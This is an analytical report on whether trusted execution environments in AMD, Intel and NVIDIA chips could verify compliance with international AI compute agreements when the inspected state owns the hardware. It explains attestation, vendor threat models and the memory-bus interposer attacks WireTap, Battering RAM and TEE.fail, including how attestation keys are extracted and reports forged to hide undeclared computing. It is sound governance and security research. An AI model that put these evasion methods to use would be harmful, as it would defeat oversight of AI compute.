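# Whether Commercial Trusted Execution Environments Can Withstand a State That Owns the Hardware

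## What a trusted execution environment proves, and what changes when its owner is the suspect

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. TEEs also support attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report of its identity, firmware and loaded software, and someone can check the signature remotely. Intel and AMD build TEEs into their server processors, and NVIDIA builds them into its GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. The vendors designed them for cloud computing, where a company rents machines and does not want the cloud operator to read its data.

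States could also use the same feature to check on each other under a compute agreement, which limits large-scale AI computing or requires its disclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that has to show its compliance the "prover" and the party that checks the "verifier". In one of the six approaches it describes, the prover's own AI chips help to verify what the prover does with them. But because the prover owns the chips, it keeps them in its own buildings, can open them in private and, if it is a state, can pay for years of laboratory work on them.

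This section uses the example of a declared site with 10,000 GPUs, in 1,250 servers of eight GPUs each. Its owner declares that the site runs only approved software, which answers users' requests with a listed set of AI models and keeps a log. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) uses a data centre of the same size with much the same declaration. Each server also needs CPUs. The eight-GPU machine tested in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) had two, and at that ratio the site has 2,500.

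### From a fused secret to a checked signature

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) traces an attestation through AMD's server TEE of the same name. At the factory, AMD sets a secret in fuses on the chip. By design, no software can read it. The AMD Secure Processor, a small separate processor on the same silicon, combines the secret with the chip's firmware version numbers through a one-way function to produce the attestation key, which signs reports. Each chip has a different key, and the key changes with the firmware version, so someone who learned the key for one version could not work out the key for another.

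When software starts up inside the TEE, the Secure Processor measures it. To measure, in this field, means to hash: to run data through a function that returns a short fingerprint, where a change to a single byte of the data gives a different fingerprint. The Secure Processor goes through the initial memory one page at a time and computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, its address, its type, its permissions)

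where SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Because each step takes in the previous digest, the final value depends on every measured page, on where it sits and on the order of loading. In a typical set-up the measured pages hold the firmware, the core of the operating system (the kernel) with its start-up options, a small initial disk and the starting state of the CPU. Files that the machine opens from a disk later on, and code that it downloads, do not enter the digest.

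The running software can now request a report of about a kilobyte. The report contains the digest, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip, some policy settings (such as whether anyone may debug the software from outside) and 64 bytes that the software supplies. A verifier normally sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and checks that it appears in those 64 bytes, because a replayed old report would have the wrong nonce. The Secure Processor signs all of these fields with the attestation key.

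The verifier then reads the chip's identity and firmware version from the report and downloads AMD's certificate for that chip's key. AMD's root key signs an intermediate key for the processor family, and the intermediate key signs the chip's certificate. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root certificate, since an attacker on the network could otherwise substitute a fake one. It checks that AMD has not revoked anything in the chain and that the signature on the report is valid before checking that the firmware is recent enough, debugging is off, and the nonce and digest match the expected values. The digest comparison only works if the verifier knows the right digest in advance, which in practice means that someone has to be able to rebuild the approved software byte for byte.

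Intel's equivalent, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), differs in its details, but *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes the same pattern for current TEEs in general. The signing key derives from a secret in the hardware, and the chain of certificates ends at the vendor, so a verifier who doubts the vendor has nothing further to check.

A report that passes verification is good evidence that a genuine chip, with known firmware, launched a known set of bytes. Asad and colleagues caution that the digest identifies the software without showing that it is correct or harmless, and that it contains no information about what happened to the software after launch.

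### How a GPU joins a confidential virtual machine

Early TEEs protected a single program in a small region of memory. Current server TEEs protect a whole virtual machine, a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others and is managed by a program called a hypervisor. Ordinarily the hypervisor can read all the memory of its virtual machines. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never has. Developers can run more or less normal software inside, which is a large part of the commercial appeal.

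AI work also needs GPUs, and NVIDIA introduced confidential computing with its H100 chip. The company's white paper, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), explains how the GPU joins the trusted environment. NVIDIA burns a private identity key into the fuses of each GPU and destroys all other copies. When NVIDIA's driver loads inside the confidential virtual machine, the driver and GPU establish a shared encryption key. The GPU also derives an attestation key and signs a certificate for it with the identity key. According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU derives the attestation key from its fused secret and the measurements of its own firmware.

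A program inside the virtual machine then checks the GPU roughly as the verifier checked the CPU. It follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of them has been revoked, sends a nonce, and receives a signed report with 64 measurement records. It then compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. If they match, the user can let the GPU start work, and from then on data travels encrypted between the CPU and GPU. On multi-GPU servers with the newer Blackwell chips, the hardware also encrypts the links between GPUs, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

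The GPU's measurements cover its firmware and configuration, but not the program that trains or runs a model. That program arrives later from the virtual machine, and the evidence about it is the digest in the CPU's report. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a CPU with its own TEE, and *C8s* (2026), a design for running confidential workloads across many servers, treats the CPU as the anchor of trust for the pair. Gu and colleagues conclude that an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection, because the virtual machine holds the code and data before they reach the GPU and has the privileges to configure it.

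*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system that places the GPU's report inside the field of the CPU's report that software can fill, so that one CPU signature covers both. Its servers repeat this about every 72 minutes, or 20 times a day. At that pace, with one confidential virtual machine per server, the declared site would send its verifier 25,000 CPU reports a day, each containing eight GPU reports, which is a manageable amount of data. But anyone able to forge the CPU's signature could combine eight genuine GPU reports with a false report of the software that was driving them.

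### What the cloud customer leaves to the operator

A cloud customer wants to keep secrets from the people who run the servers, and NVIDIA's stated goals follow from this. In Nertney's list, the host must not be able to read or alter the customer's code and data, and simple taps on the wiring outside the GPU package must not expose them.

Asad and colleagues point out that the cloud company is untrusted as the operator of the hypervisor but trusted as the keeper of the hardware, since the design assumes it will not attack the chips physically. (AMD's security bulletin *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) places physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.) For most customers this is a reasonable assumption, because a cloud company that opened its own servers to steal from tenants would risk its business. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) relies on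 this concern for reputation as a deterrent. It also notes that an ordinary attestation report contains nothing about where the machine is or who can touch it, so a dishonest operator could run the work on hardware on its own premises and still return a valid report. *Proof of Cloud* therefore adds a second signature, from a known cloud company, to show that the machine is in one of that company's data centres.

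*Attestable Audit* (2026) goes further and recommends that a party with an incentive to cheat should not have physical access to the attesting machine, partly because researchers have already extracted attestation keys from current TEEs with cheap equipment. It suggests using a neutral host. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to certify its software, but at the declared site it would mean moving 1,250 servers out of the custody of the state that bought them, and a state might well refuse to sign an agreement on those terms.

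The customer can also withhold its workload if attestation fails. In the system of Patidar and colleagues, the virtual machine arrives on an encrypted disk, and a key service releases the disk's key only after attestation succeeds. A treaty verifier has nothing comparable to withhold, because the owner of the declared site already has the chips, the models and the data. Whoever controls the server can also turn off NVIDIA's confidential mode with a GPU reset, after which the GPU keeps computing but stops sending valid reports. The verifier therefore has to count missing reports against the owner, which requires knowing how many to expect. Even a full set of reports would not rule out undeclared work, since each report covers one virtual machine and the owner could run other work beside it.

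### Keeping secrets and telling the truth

The owner of the declared site has no interest in most of what a TEE hides, because it gains nothing by reading its own model weights out of its own memory. It may want to read other people's data handled at the site, or the questions in the confidential tests that Baker and colleagues envisage verifiers running on a prover's models. The attestation key matters most, because with it the owner can forge attestation reports.

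An owner who had the key of one server could run any program outside the TEE and still pass every check described above. Whenever the verifier sent a nonce, the owner could write a report containing the approved digest, the right firmware versions and that nonce, and sign it with the key. Gloria Z observes that whoever holds such a key can produce valid reports for arbitrary measurements without having the chip.

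The other route leaves the signature genuine and changes the software after the measurement. The owner might alter the running code in memory, or use a flaw in the approved software to take control of it. Cloud customers worry about such flaws too, but they usually chose the software and want it to be sound. At the declared site, the owner or a company under its authority probably wrote the software, and could leave a flaw in it on purpose for later use. Gloria Z distinguishes checking that your own code runs unaltered on someone else's machine from the harder task of checking someone else's code there, where a correct digest may belong to a program that does the wrong thing. Frequent attestation doesn't necessarily reveal later changes. On AMD's system, each new report repeats the digest from launch, so 20 reports a day can all be accurate about the start-up and miss a change made an hour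 later. Some designs narrow the gap by measuring a small start-up program that enforces a fixed configuration on everything that follows, but the verifier still depends on that program and the kernel beneath it having no exploitable flaw.

Encryption alone does not stop this kind of interference. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the commands passing between the driver and the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but the pointers that mark positions in the queue were not. A hostile host could therefore make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, though it could not rewrite them. This does little harm to a customer who cares about secrecy, but it matters more to a verifier who relies on the software having run as written.

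Baker and colleagues' priorities reflect the difference. For verification through the prover's own chips, they require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software and which nobody should be able to disable without leaving traces. They also require the chip to have a private signing key that the prover cannot read or overwrite undetected. They list confidential computing, the feature that customers pay for, as helpful but not required. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposals in this area, rates TEE-based attestation on AI chips as still needing research before it is fit for governance.

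The network that Patidar and colleagues describe is already in production, renting out machines that belong to anonymous strangers. These owners earn money for each machine that attests correctly, so they have a motive to fake attestation. The threat model gives them full physical control of the hardware but assumes that they cannot forge attestation signatures. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking reports from different vendors, likewise assumes that nobody can make a TEE sign false measurements. The assumption is reasonable for both projects, since they set out to build something on top of the hardware. The network's existence is evidence that customers accept the assumption, but not that it would hold against a state.

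A verifier also needs attestation reports to identify individual chips, which a customer does not, because the verifier has to count machines. AMD's usual attestation key identifies the chip. Some cloud companies dislike this because it lets outsiders fingerprint their hardware, and AMD offers them an alternative key whose certificates omit the chip's identifier. Asad and colleagues regard the two keys as giving equivalent assurance that a report came from genuine AMD hardware, which is all that a customer needs. But if reports did not identify chips, an owner who extracted a single key might be able to forge reports for many servers. With chip-specific keys, the owner would have to extract one from every server whose reports it wanted to forge, which for a tenth of the declared site means 125 servers.

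## Why vendors exclude physical attacks, and whom that leaves out

The owner of the declared site can open its servers at any time, so the verifier needs to know what the chip vendors promise about a machine controlled by an adversary, which is rather little. Each vendor has a threat model, which lists the attacks it designed the product to resist, and each leaves out some or all of the attacks that need physical access (the physical-attack exclusion). Intel, AMD and NVIDIA exclude different attacks, which causes problems in a server that contains parts from two of them.

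### Where each vendor draws the line

Writing for NVIDIA in 2023, Nertney divides physical attacks on the H100 into "basic" ones, which the chip should resist, and "sophisticated" ones, which are out of scope. His example of a basic attack is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to observe or alter the traffic. He mentions interposers on PCIe, which joins the CPU to the GPU, and on DDR, the ordinary memory modules that plug in beside the CPU. His list of out-of-scope threats gives no examples of a sophisticated attack, but opening the GPU package and probing the silicon would presumably count.

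The GPU encrypts its PCIe traffic and attaches a tag to each message that reveals any alteration. Both ends also count messages, so a recorded message fails if someone sends it again. Confidential mode shuts the GPU's hardware debugging port as well. For data in DDR memory, however, Nertney relies on whatever encryption the CPU vendor supplies, and the CPU vendors don't promise to defeat an interposer there.

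Intel (2026) sets out its current position in *Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*. Its server TEEs can run in two modes, and the stronger one adds a short check value to each small block of memory. Against physical attacks on memory, Intel claims the following:

| Attack | Logical integrity mode | Cryptographic integrity mode |
|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Partial protection | Partial protection |
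| Altering data | None | Partial protection |
| Replaying old data | None | None |

"Partial" protection against reading covers an attacker who sees the encrypted memory only once, for example by resetting a machine and copying what remains in its memory modules. Under a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker who can watch indefinitely, such as the owner of the declared site, can build a dictionary of what each ciphertext stands for.

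For AMD, Asad and colleagues exclude memory-bus interposers, voltage glitching (disturbing a chip's power supply to cause an error an attacker can exploit) and opening the chip package. In their primer, they trust the host of a running machine, but not the data-centre technicians who handle machines that are switched off.

An interposer on DDR memory therefore counts as a basic attack in NVIDIA's paper but is out of scope for AMD. The evidence about what software is driving the GPUs comes from the CPU, so the verifier at the declared site gets AMD's promise, which is the weaker of the two.

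NVIDIA's marketing for its newer chips emphasises speed and coverage. Its product page for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations, *Confidential AI Solutions*, offers confidentiality and integrity at nearly full performance, including in shared and cloud environments. According to VentureBeat, the rack-sized Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts every bus. This extends the defence against basic attacks to more of the wiring, but encrypting the links between packages does not protect what is inside them, including the GPU's own memory. VentureBeat also cautions that hardware confidentiality alone won't stop a determined adversary. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a finding by the research organisation RAND that the H100's existing security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

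### What the vendors said after the 2025 attacks

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three interposer attacks on server memory, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) summarise TEE.fail in a poster of the same name. Intel responded to WireTap by saying that the attack assumes an adversary with direct physical access and so lies outside the threat model (The Hacker News, 2025). Intel and AMD said much the same about Battering RAM. According to SecurityWeek, Intel also pointed to multi-key memory encryption, a feature of some of its processors that can give additional protection, and urged customers to protect their machines physically. Both modes in Intel's 2026 table are based on multi-key encryption, so the protection it adds against this kind of attacker is partial at best. The advice about physical protection is sound for a cloud customer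 choosing where to rent, but at the declared site the suspect would be the one protecting the machines.

TEE.fail extended the method to machines with DDR5, the current type of server memory. In its announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel acknowledged that the attack reached processors up to the Xeon 6 and left unchanged its statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD said it planned no mitigations, as it had in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, its response to an attack that requires access to the motherboard. The researchers, quoted in SecurityWeek, said TEE.fail also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on the CPU's attestation.

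AMD's practice is less rigid than its bulletins suggest. Asad and colleagues call the exclusions architectural, rather than gaps for a later version to close, but they also report that AMD "has begun narrowing the category". Current AMD firmware checks at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which the earlier BadRAM attack relied on, and the attestation report records that the check ran. AMD went a little further in August 2026. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a way to run an attacker's code on the Secure Processor, the part that signs attestation reports. AMD classed the attack, which needs physical access, as outside the threat model, but had already released fixes for several generations of its server chips.

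In both cases, AMD could fix the problem in firmware, but SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can patch Battering RAM. The pattern suggests that AMD will fix a physical attack when the fix is easy but doesn't promise to, so a verifier could not count on a fix for the next attack.

The exclusion also weakens the firmware version check that verifiers normally rely on. When a vendor accepts a flaw as in scope, it can issue new firmware, and verifiers can then reject reports from older versions. For the memory-bus attacks, verifiers have no repaired version to require. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that Intel issued no CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws) and that the weakness lasts as long as the hardware does. A fully updated chip at the declared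 site would pass every firmware version check and still be open to attack.

### The commercial argument with a state as owner

In a public cloud, vendors have good commercial reasons to exclude physical attacks. Data centres have guards, and their operators have reputations to lose. An attack on a live server usually costs more than one customer's data is worth, while stronger protection would make the service slower and more expensive for every customer.

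The Ritual developer says Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, and argues that an interposer attack there would be "loud". Someone would have to get the equipment past security, fit it to a running machine and retrieve the data, and several people would know. Intel seems to take a similar view, since it warns in an older white paper on memory encryption that small sites away from data centres lack guards and hardened walls. But at the declared site the guards work for the attacker, and can keep out inspectors as well as thieves. Several people would still have to know about the attack, and one of them might talk, though a state can pick staff with security clearances and prosecute anyone who leaks.

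Intel has designed a partial remedy for customers, called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. The tooling had not shipped when the Ritual developer wrote about it. The endorsement would help a customer tell a server run by Google from one run by a stranger. It would not help a treaty verifier, who already knows that the state owns the machine.

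Reputational risk is also different for a state. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that a single whistleblower could destroy a cloud company's multi-billion-dollar business. A state doesn't risk losing customers this way. It would risk the collapse of the agreement and the other parties' response, which may be serious, but it might judge the advantage worth the risk.

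Handing the site to a private cloud company would not necessarily help either, because the company would still answer to a government. The Ritual developer illustrates such compulsion with national security letters, which are US demands for records that come with a gag order, and counts more than 11,000 of them in 2023. An order to fit an interposer goes further than a demand for records, so the count is weak evidence of how often a government could obtain this kind of help. Even so, if a state has decided to cheat on a treaty, the commercial interests of a company on its territory are unlikely to stop it.

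The same essay speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of the processors they ship, and that a government could force them to hand those secrets over. If so, a vendor's home government could forge reports without touching a server, and the other parties to an agreement would have to worry about that government in particular.

A physical attack may be worth its cost even when the attacker isn't a state. The Hacker News reports that WireTap needs about $1,000 of equipment and Battering RAM less than $50, and that on blockchain networks that rely on TEEs, an attacker could read confidential transactions or collect rewards it had not earned. For a cloud company, attacking may still not be worthwhile. A state that owns the hardware could gain more than one customer's data, because forged reports could hide what an entire site is doing. It also pays the fixed cost of developing a method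 only once. If that cost were $10 million, it would come to $8,000 for each of the 1,250 servers, before the further cost of attacking each one.

Stronger protection against physical attacks also has drawbacks. Intel's stronger mode stores its check values in memory that would otherwise help correct errors, which avoids slowing the machine down but makes it less reliable. Software can also hinder the dictionary attack by mixing fresh random values into the data on every write, but this takes extra storage. Ansari cites experience with smartcards and payment terminals, where resisting an attacker who measures power use or similar signals takes up chip area, power and design effort. Makers design those products expecting some of the people holding them to attack them, so the industry can build for a hostile holder when the buyer wants it to.

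In a compute agreement, the prover buys the chips. The verifier would benefit from stronger protection against physical attacks, but a prover that wanted to keep the option of cheating would prefer weaker protection. Cloud customers have little reason to pay for stronger protection, so vendors probably won't offer it unless the agreement requires it or governments pay for it.

### Whether the vendors ever promised it

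The vendors can reply that they never offered protection against such an owner. For AMD this is fair. Its bulletins on the memory attacks refer customers to a published table of threats, which AMD says puts attacks of this kind out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's 2026 table excludes them just as clearly.

Some other statements were less precise. An earlier Intel white paper said that TDX helps to keep data secure from most software attacks and "many hardware-based attacks", which leaves unclear whether memory interposers are included. NVIDIA's position is harder to defend. Nertney's list of goals states that interposers on DDR memory cannot leak data or code, but that protection depends on processors whose makers do not guarantee it.

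Even where the reply is fair, it settles only what a customer may complain about. A government that based a treaty on these chips would be using them for a purpose their makers expressly decline to support. It would need its own evidence of what an attack costs and its own estimate of what the other side can spend.

### Three scales for an attacker's budget

An attacker's budget here means the money, people, time, equipment and access they can put into one attack. Three scales help describe it, though they were designed with different attackers in mind.

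The oldest of these classifications comes from IBM's *Transaction Security System* (1991), in which Abraham, Dolan and colleagues sorted attackers into three classes. Class I, "clever outsiders", are intelligent people with limited knowledge of the system and moderately sophisticated equipment, who tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Class II, "knowledgeable insiders", have specialised training, some understanding of the system's parts and often very good instruments. Class III, "funded organisations", can assemble teams of specialists, design new attacks and use the most advanced analysis tools, and may recruit Class II insiders. A state that owns the chips belongs in Class III, but so does a large criminal group or a rival manufacturer, and the scale doesn't distinguish between budgets of $1 million and $1 billion.

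RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) puts numbers on the differences. It grades operations by "operational capacity", or OC, and describes the most that each level could involve:

| Level | Kind of operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 |
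| OC3 | Crime syndicate or insider | 10 | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operation by a leading cyber-capable institution | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable institutions | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The levels describe operations, so the same state can operate at more than one level. A leading cyber power could run an OC4 effort against its own chips as routine work, and an OC5 effort if its leaders thought the agreement important enough. Divided among the servers at the declared site, the OC5 budget is $800,000 per server, probably more than each server cost. A smaller state might not reach OC5, but it could still use methods that others had published or were willing to share.

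RAND designed the scale around thieves trying to steal AI models from companies, who have to spend part of their budget on getting in and staying unnoticed. The owner of the declared site already has the machines and can practise on spare ones. It can destroy a few dozen chips while learning, if the verifier's accounting allows it to report them as ordinary failures. At any given level on the scale, the owner can therefore do more to the hardware than a thief could.

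Ansari's scale is the only one of the three designed for hardware that enforces rules on AI. Tier 1 covers commercial actors avoiding licence costs or reporting duties, mostly by tampering with firmware or disguising their workloads. Tier 2 covers well-funded non-state groups, which can measure a chip's power use or glitch its voltage with tools anyone can buy. Tier 3 covers nation-states, whose laboratories can strip a chip's packaging, place probes on its circuits and rewire them with a focused ion beam. Ansari doubts they could do this to thousands of chips.

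The state that owns the declared site is in Tier 3, but what it can do depends on who made its chips. Ansari considers a backdoor added during design, packaging or manufacture the more serious threat from states, since it would affect a whole production run. A state that buys its chips abroad would have to infiltrate a foreign supply chain to add one. This would be much easier for a state whose own companies make the chips, and the certificates used to authenticate those chips would trace back to a company under its authority.

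The memory-bus attacks do not fit well into Ansari's scheme, which treats physical attacks as realistic from Tier 2 upwards. The equipment for WireTap costs about as much as the budget RAND assumes for an amateur attacker, although specialists had to invent the method. A commercial firm that wanted to fake its reports could now afford to copy it. A state has far more money than these attacks require, and its larger budget matters mainly for attacking parts of the machine that nobody has yet found a similarly cheap way into.

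## Encrypted memory outside the processor and the cost of reading it

The cheap attacks of 2025 all go through the memory modules. A CPU can hold only a small part of a program's data in its caches, and the rest travels over wires on the motherboard to modules that anyone with access to the machine can unplug. Asad and colleagues draw AMD's trust boundary at the edge of the CPU package, so the chip has to encrypt whatever leaves it. Intel's design is similar. Both companies chose a kind of encryption for their server chips that is fast and takes up no extra memory but lets an observer see when data repeats.

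### How the encryption reveals repeats

The encryption engines sit between the CPU's caches and the memory bus. According to Intel, its chips handle memory in lines of 64 bytes and encrypt each line as four separate blocks of 16 bytes, using the standard cipher AES. If the engine treated every block in exactly the same way, equal blocks would look equal anywhere in memory, and a long run of zeros would stand out. Intel and AMD avoid this by mixing in a value called a tweak, which depends on the block's physical address. Leaving out some detail, the calculation is

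ciphertext = E(data ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where E is AES with a secret key, T is the tweak, and ⊕ (exclusive or) compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ.

The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and the address where the data is stored. Equal data at two addresses therefore gives unrelated ciphertexts, but writing the same data to the same address under the same key always gives the same ciphertext. Cryptographers call this deterministic encryption. AMD moved from 128-bit to 256-bit keys with its Genoa generation of server chips, but a longer key doesn't prevent an attacker from looking for repeats, because that doesn't require finding the key.

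Suppose a small program uses two blocks of memory, A and B, and each holds a digit from 0 to 3. The table shows both blocks at four moments, with the ciphertexts shortened to two characters.

| Moment | Digit in A | Ciphertext at A | Digit in B | Ciphertext at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | m9 | 2 | r5 |
| 2 | 0 | k7 | 2 | r5 |
| 3 | 2 | m9 | 1 | h3 |
| 4 | 3 | x4 | 1 | h3 |

Someone watching the memory bus sees only the ciphertexts. From these, they can tell that A returned at moment 3 to the digit it held at moment 1, and that B changed once. They can't tell that A and B began with the same digit, because the two addresses have different tweaks.

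So far the observer can see a pattern but not the digits. The observer may also know the program, however, and at the declared site the owner may have written it. If the program always starts by counting 0, 1, 2, 3 in block A, the observer sees k7, q2, m9, x4 in that order and learns which encrypted value stands for each digit in A. From then on it can read A's digits as 2, 0, 2, 3 without learning the key.

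A real block can hold 2^128 different values, far too many for a complete dictionary, so the method works only where a program writes one of a few values. Digital signature software often does this. It splits a secret number into short pieces and, for each piece, fetches an entry from a small precomputed table. With four-bit pieces, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit number takes 64 fetches. Anyone who can recognise the ciphertexts of the 16 entries can work out the value of the piece used in each fetch. Chuang and colleagues report that a single signature was enough to reveal an Intel attestation key.

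AMD and Intel have already dealt with this weakness where the attacker is software. After researchers showed that a hostile hypervisor could read a virtual machine's ciphertext and look for repeats, AMD added ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading the encrypted data. Intel's chips return a fixed pattern when other software tries to read a protected line of memory. Both defences work inside the CPU, so they don't stop an interposer, which sits outside it. Chuang and colleagues used one to extract signing keys from a virtual machine on an AMD chip that has ciphertext hiding. In that attack they targeted OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose signing code takes the same time whatever the key is. This protects the key from attackers who time the code, but not from those who can see the ciphertexts.

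### Integrity, freshness and the price of large memories

Encryption only hides data. Integrity protection also lets a chip detect altered data in memory, and freshness protection lets it detect old data that someone has put back. A verifier probably needs both more than it needs secrecy, since the owner of the declared site would want to change what the approved software does. In the toy example, the owner could wait until moment 4 and put k7 back into block A, and the CPU would read a 0 where the program had written a 3. If A counted the jobs that the site had to declare, the count would be three too low.

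The stronger of Intel's two modes would not detect an old line written back to memory. The chip computes a 28-bit check value for each line from the ciphertext, the tweak and a secret key, and stores it beside the data. A random guess succeeds about once in 268 million tries, and when a check fails the chip withholds the data and marks the line as corrupt. But an old line and its old check value still make a valid pair, because the calculation does not depend on when the CPU wrote the line. The encryption also remains deterministic, so the check value does not protect against an attacker who only reads memory.

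To detect a replay, the chip has to store something about the latest write. Intel's first TEE, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), was introduced on PC processors and protects a single program rather than a whole virtual machine. The original version of SGX kept a counter for each protected block and raised it at every write. The counter also went into the tweak, so writing the same data again produced a new ciphertext. In the toy example, block A would show four unrelated ciphertexts, and k7 would fail the check at moment 4 because its counter would be out of date.

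The counters took up too much room on the chip, so SGX stored most of them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could replay them too. It protected them with further counters, in a tree whose top level stayed on the CPU. Reading one block could require fetching and checking a counter at every level.

This worked well for small memories. According to *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2019), programs could use at most 93.5 MB of the 128 MB set aside on any SGX chip then available. A server that feeds eight GPUs could not do much with that. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains why Intel did not just enlarge the tree. Each extra level multiplies the protected memory by eight but adds another fetch, and fetches already took up enough memory bandwidth to slow programs that used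 a lot of protected memory. Intel could instead have kept more counters on the chip, but protected memory then grows only in proportion to the on-chip storage. Going from 128 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 8,192, would have taken five more levels or 8,192 times the on-chip storage.

Intel removed the tree from its server chips and kept only the encryption, which adds a small delay to each memory access. An Intel support page gives the new limit as 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB for a machine with two. The paper by Johnson and colleagues, which Intel first published in March 2021, acknowledges what this gave up and lists the limits on physical protection that Intel repeated in its 2026 table. It appeared more than four years before TEE.fail, so the attacks of 2025 exploited a weakness that Intel had already documented, and they showed how much exploiting it costs.

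There was a real trade-off between performance and protection, but researchers have since reduced it in two designs, neither of which is a product. Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024), in *SecScale*, describe a design that restores replay protection for server-sized memories, partly by letting the CPU start work on data before it has finished checking it. They found it about 10% faster than the nearest competing design. The other design keeps compressed counters in memory that an attacker cannot physically reach. In published simulations, full protection with this design slowed the system by about 3% even under extreme load.

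Even the full tree left memory addresses exposed, because ordinary memory modules need to receive them unencrypted. Lee and colleagues used an interposer to record the addresses that a program on the original SGX was reading and writing, and from the pattern they recovered most of the sensitive data in two applications, a spell checker and a data store. At the declared site, the owner could use this method to learn something about the confidential tests a verifier runs on the owner's models, but not to alter anything.

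### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each of the three attacks requires someone to open the server, fit an interposer between the processor and a memory module, and restart the machine. WireTap and TEE.fail only read the memory traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it.

| Attack | Memory | Target | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 | Within 45 minutes | Attestation key |
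| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 | Immediate, once switched on | Access to protected memory; alteration and replay |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | One signing operation for the Intel key | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from software on AMD |

The times leave out fitting the equipment and, more importantly, the research behind the method.

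Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap from second-hand electronics and slowed the memory traffic so that old equipment could record it. It worked against Intel's third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4, the previous type of server memory. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that they had the attestation key within 45 minutes. The production network that Patidar and colleagues describe attests every 72 minutes, so even frequent attestation would not necessarily reveal an extraction in progress. The restart would be easier to notice, but servers restart for many ordinary reasons.

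Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an interposer that makes two memory addresses lead to the same physical location. Software allowed to use one address can then reach data that belongs to the other. Intel and AMD both check for such overlaps when a machine starts, but the interposer behaves normally during start-up and begins redirecting later, "with just a flip of a switch", the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). The attestation report would still accurately record that the check had run.

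KU Leuven says an attacker with limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker, could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The interposer is a circuit board, and an inspector who opened the right server while it was fitted would find it, but the owner of the declared site could remove it before a visit. Intel's mode with the check value resists the attack better, because the cheap interposer can replay a line's data but not the check value stored beside it. A more capable device could in principle replay both, though it would be much harder to build.

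The declared site's servers would probably use DDR5, so the TEE.fail attack applies to them most directly. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server chips, both current when they published. They built their interposer with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. The Intel machines had the status "UpToDate", which Intel's attestation service gives to machines with every available fix. The researchers extracted from these machines the key that certifies a server's attestation keys. They could then certify their own keys and use them to sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, and the reports passed verification.

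The attack achieved less on AMD. *TEE Anchor* points out that SGX and TDX hold their attestation keys in main memory, where a memory attack can reach them. AMD's Secure Processor signs reports itself, and the key that Chuang and colleagues took from the AMD machine belonged to software inside the virtual machine. If the declared site ran on AMD processors, its owner could not use this attack to forge the CPU's report. The owner might still steal the key that the approved software uses to sign its log and write a false log, while every attestation report remained genuine. If the software made a new key at each start, the owner would have to repeat the theft.

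The researchers also tested how a forged Intel report affects GPU attestation. They presented a valid NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran two applications, a notebook tool for programmers and a front end for a language model, without TEE protection. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation. The researchers didn't need to break into a GPU because the GPU's report was genuine. Checking reports against a list of the site's registered GPUs would catch one borrowed from outside, but the owner could use reports from its own 10,000 registered GPUs.

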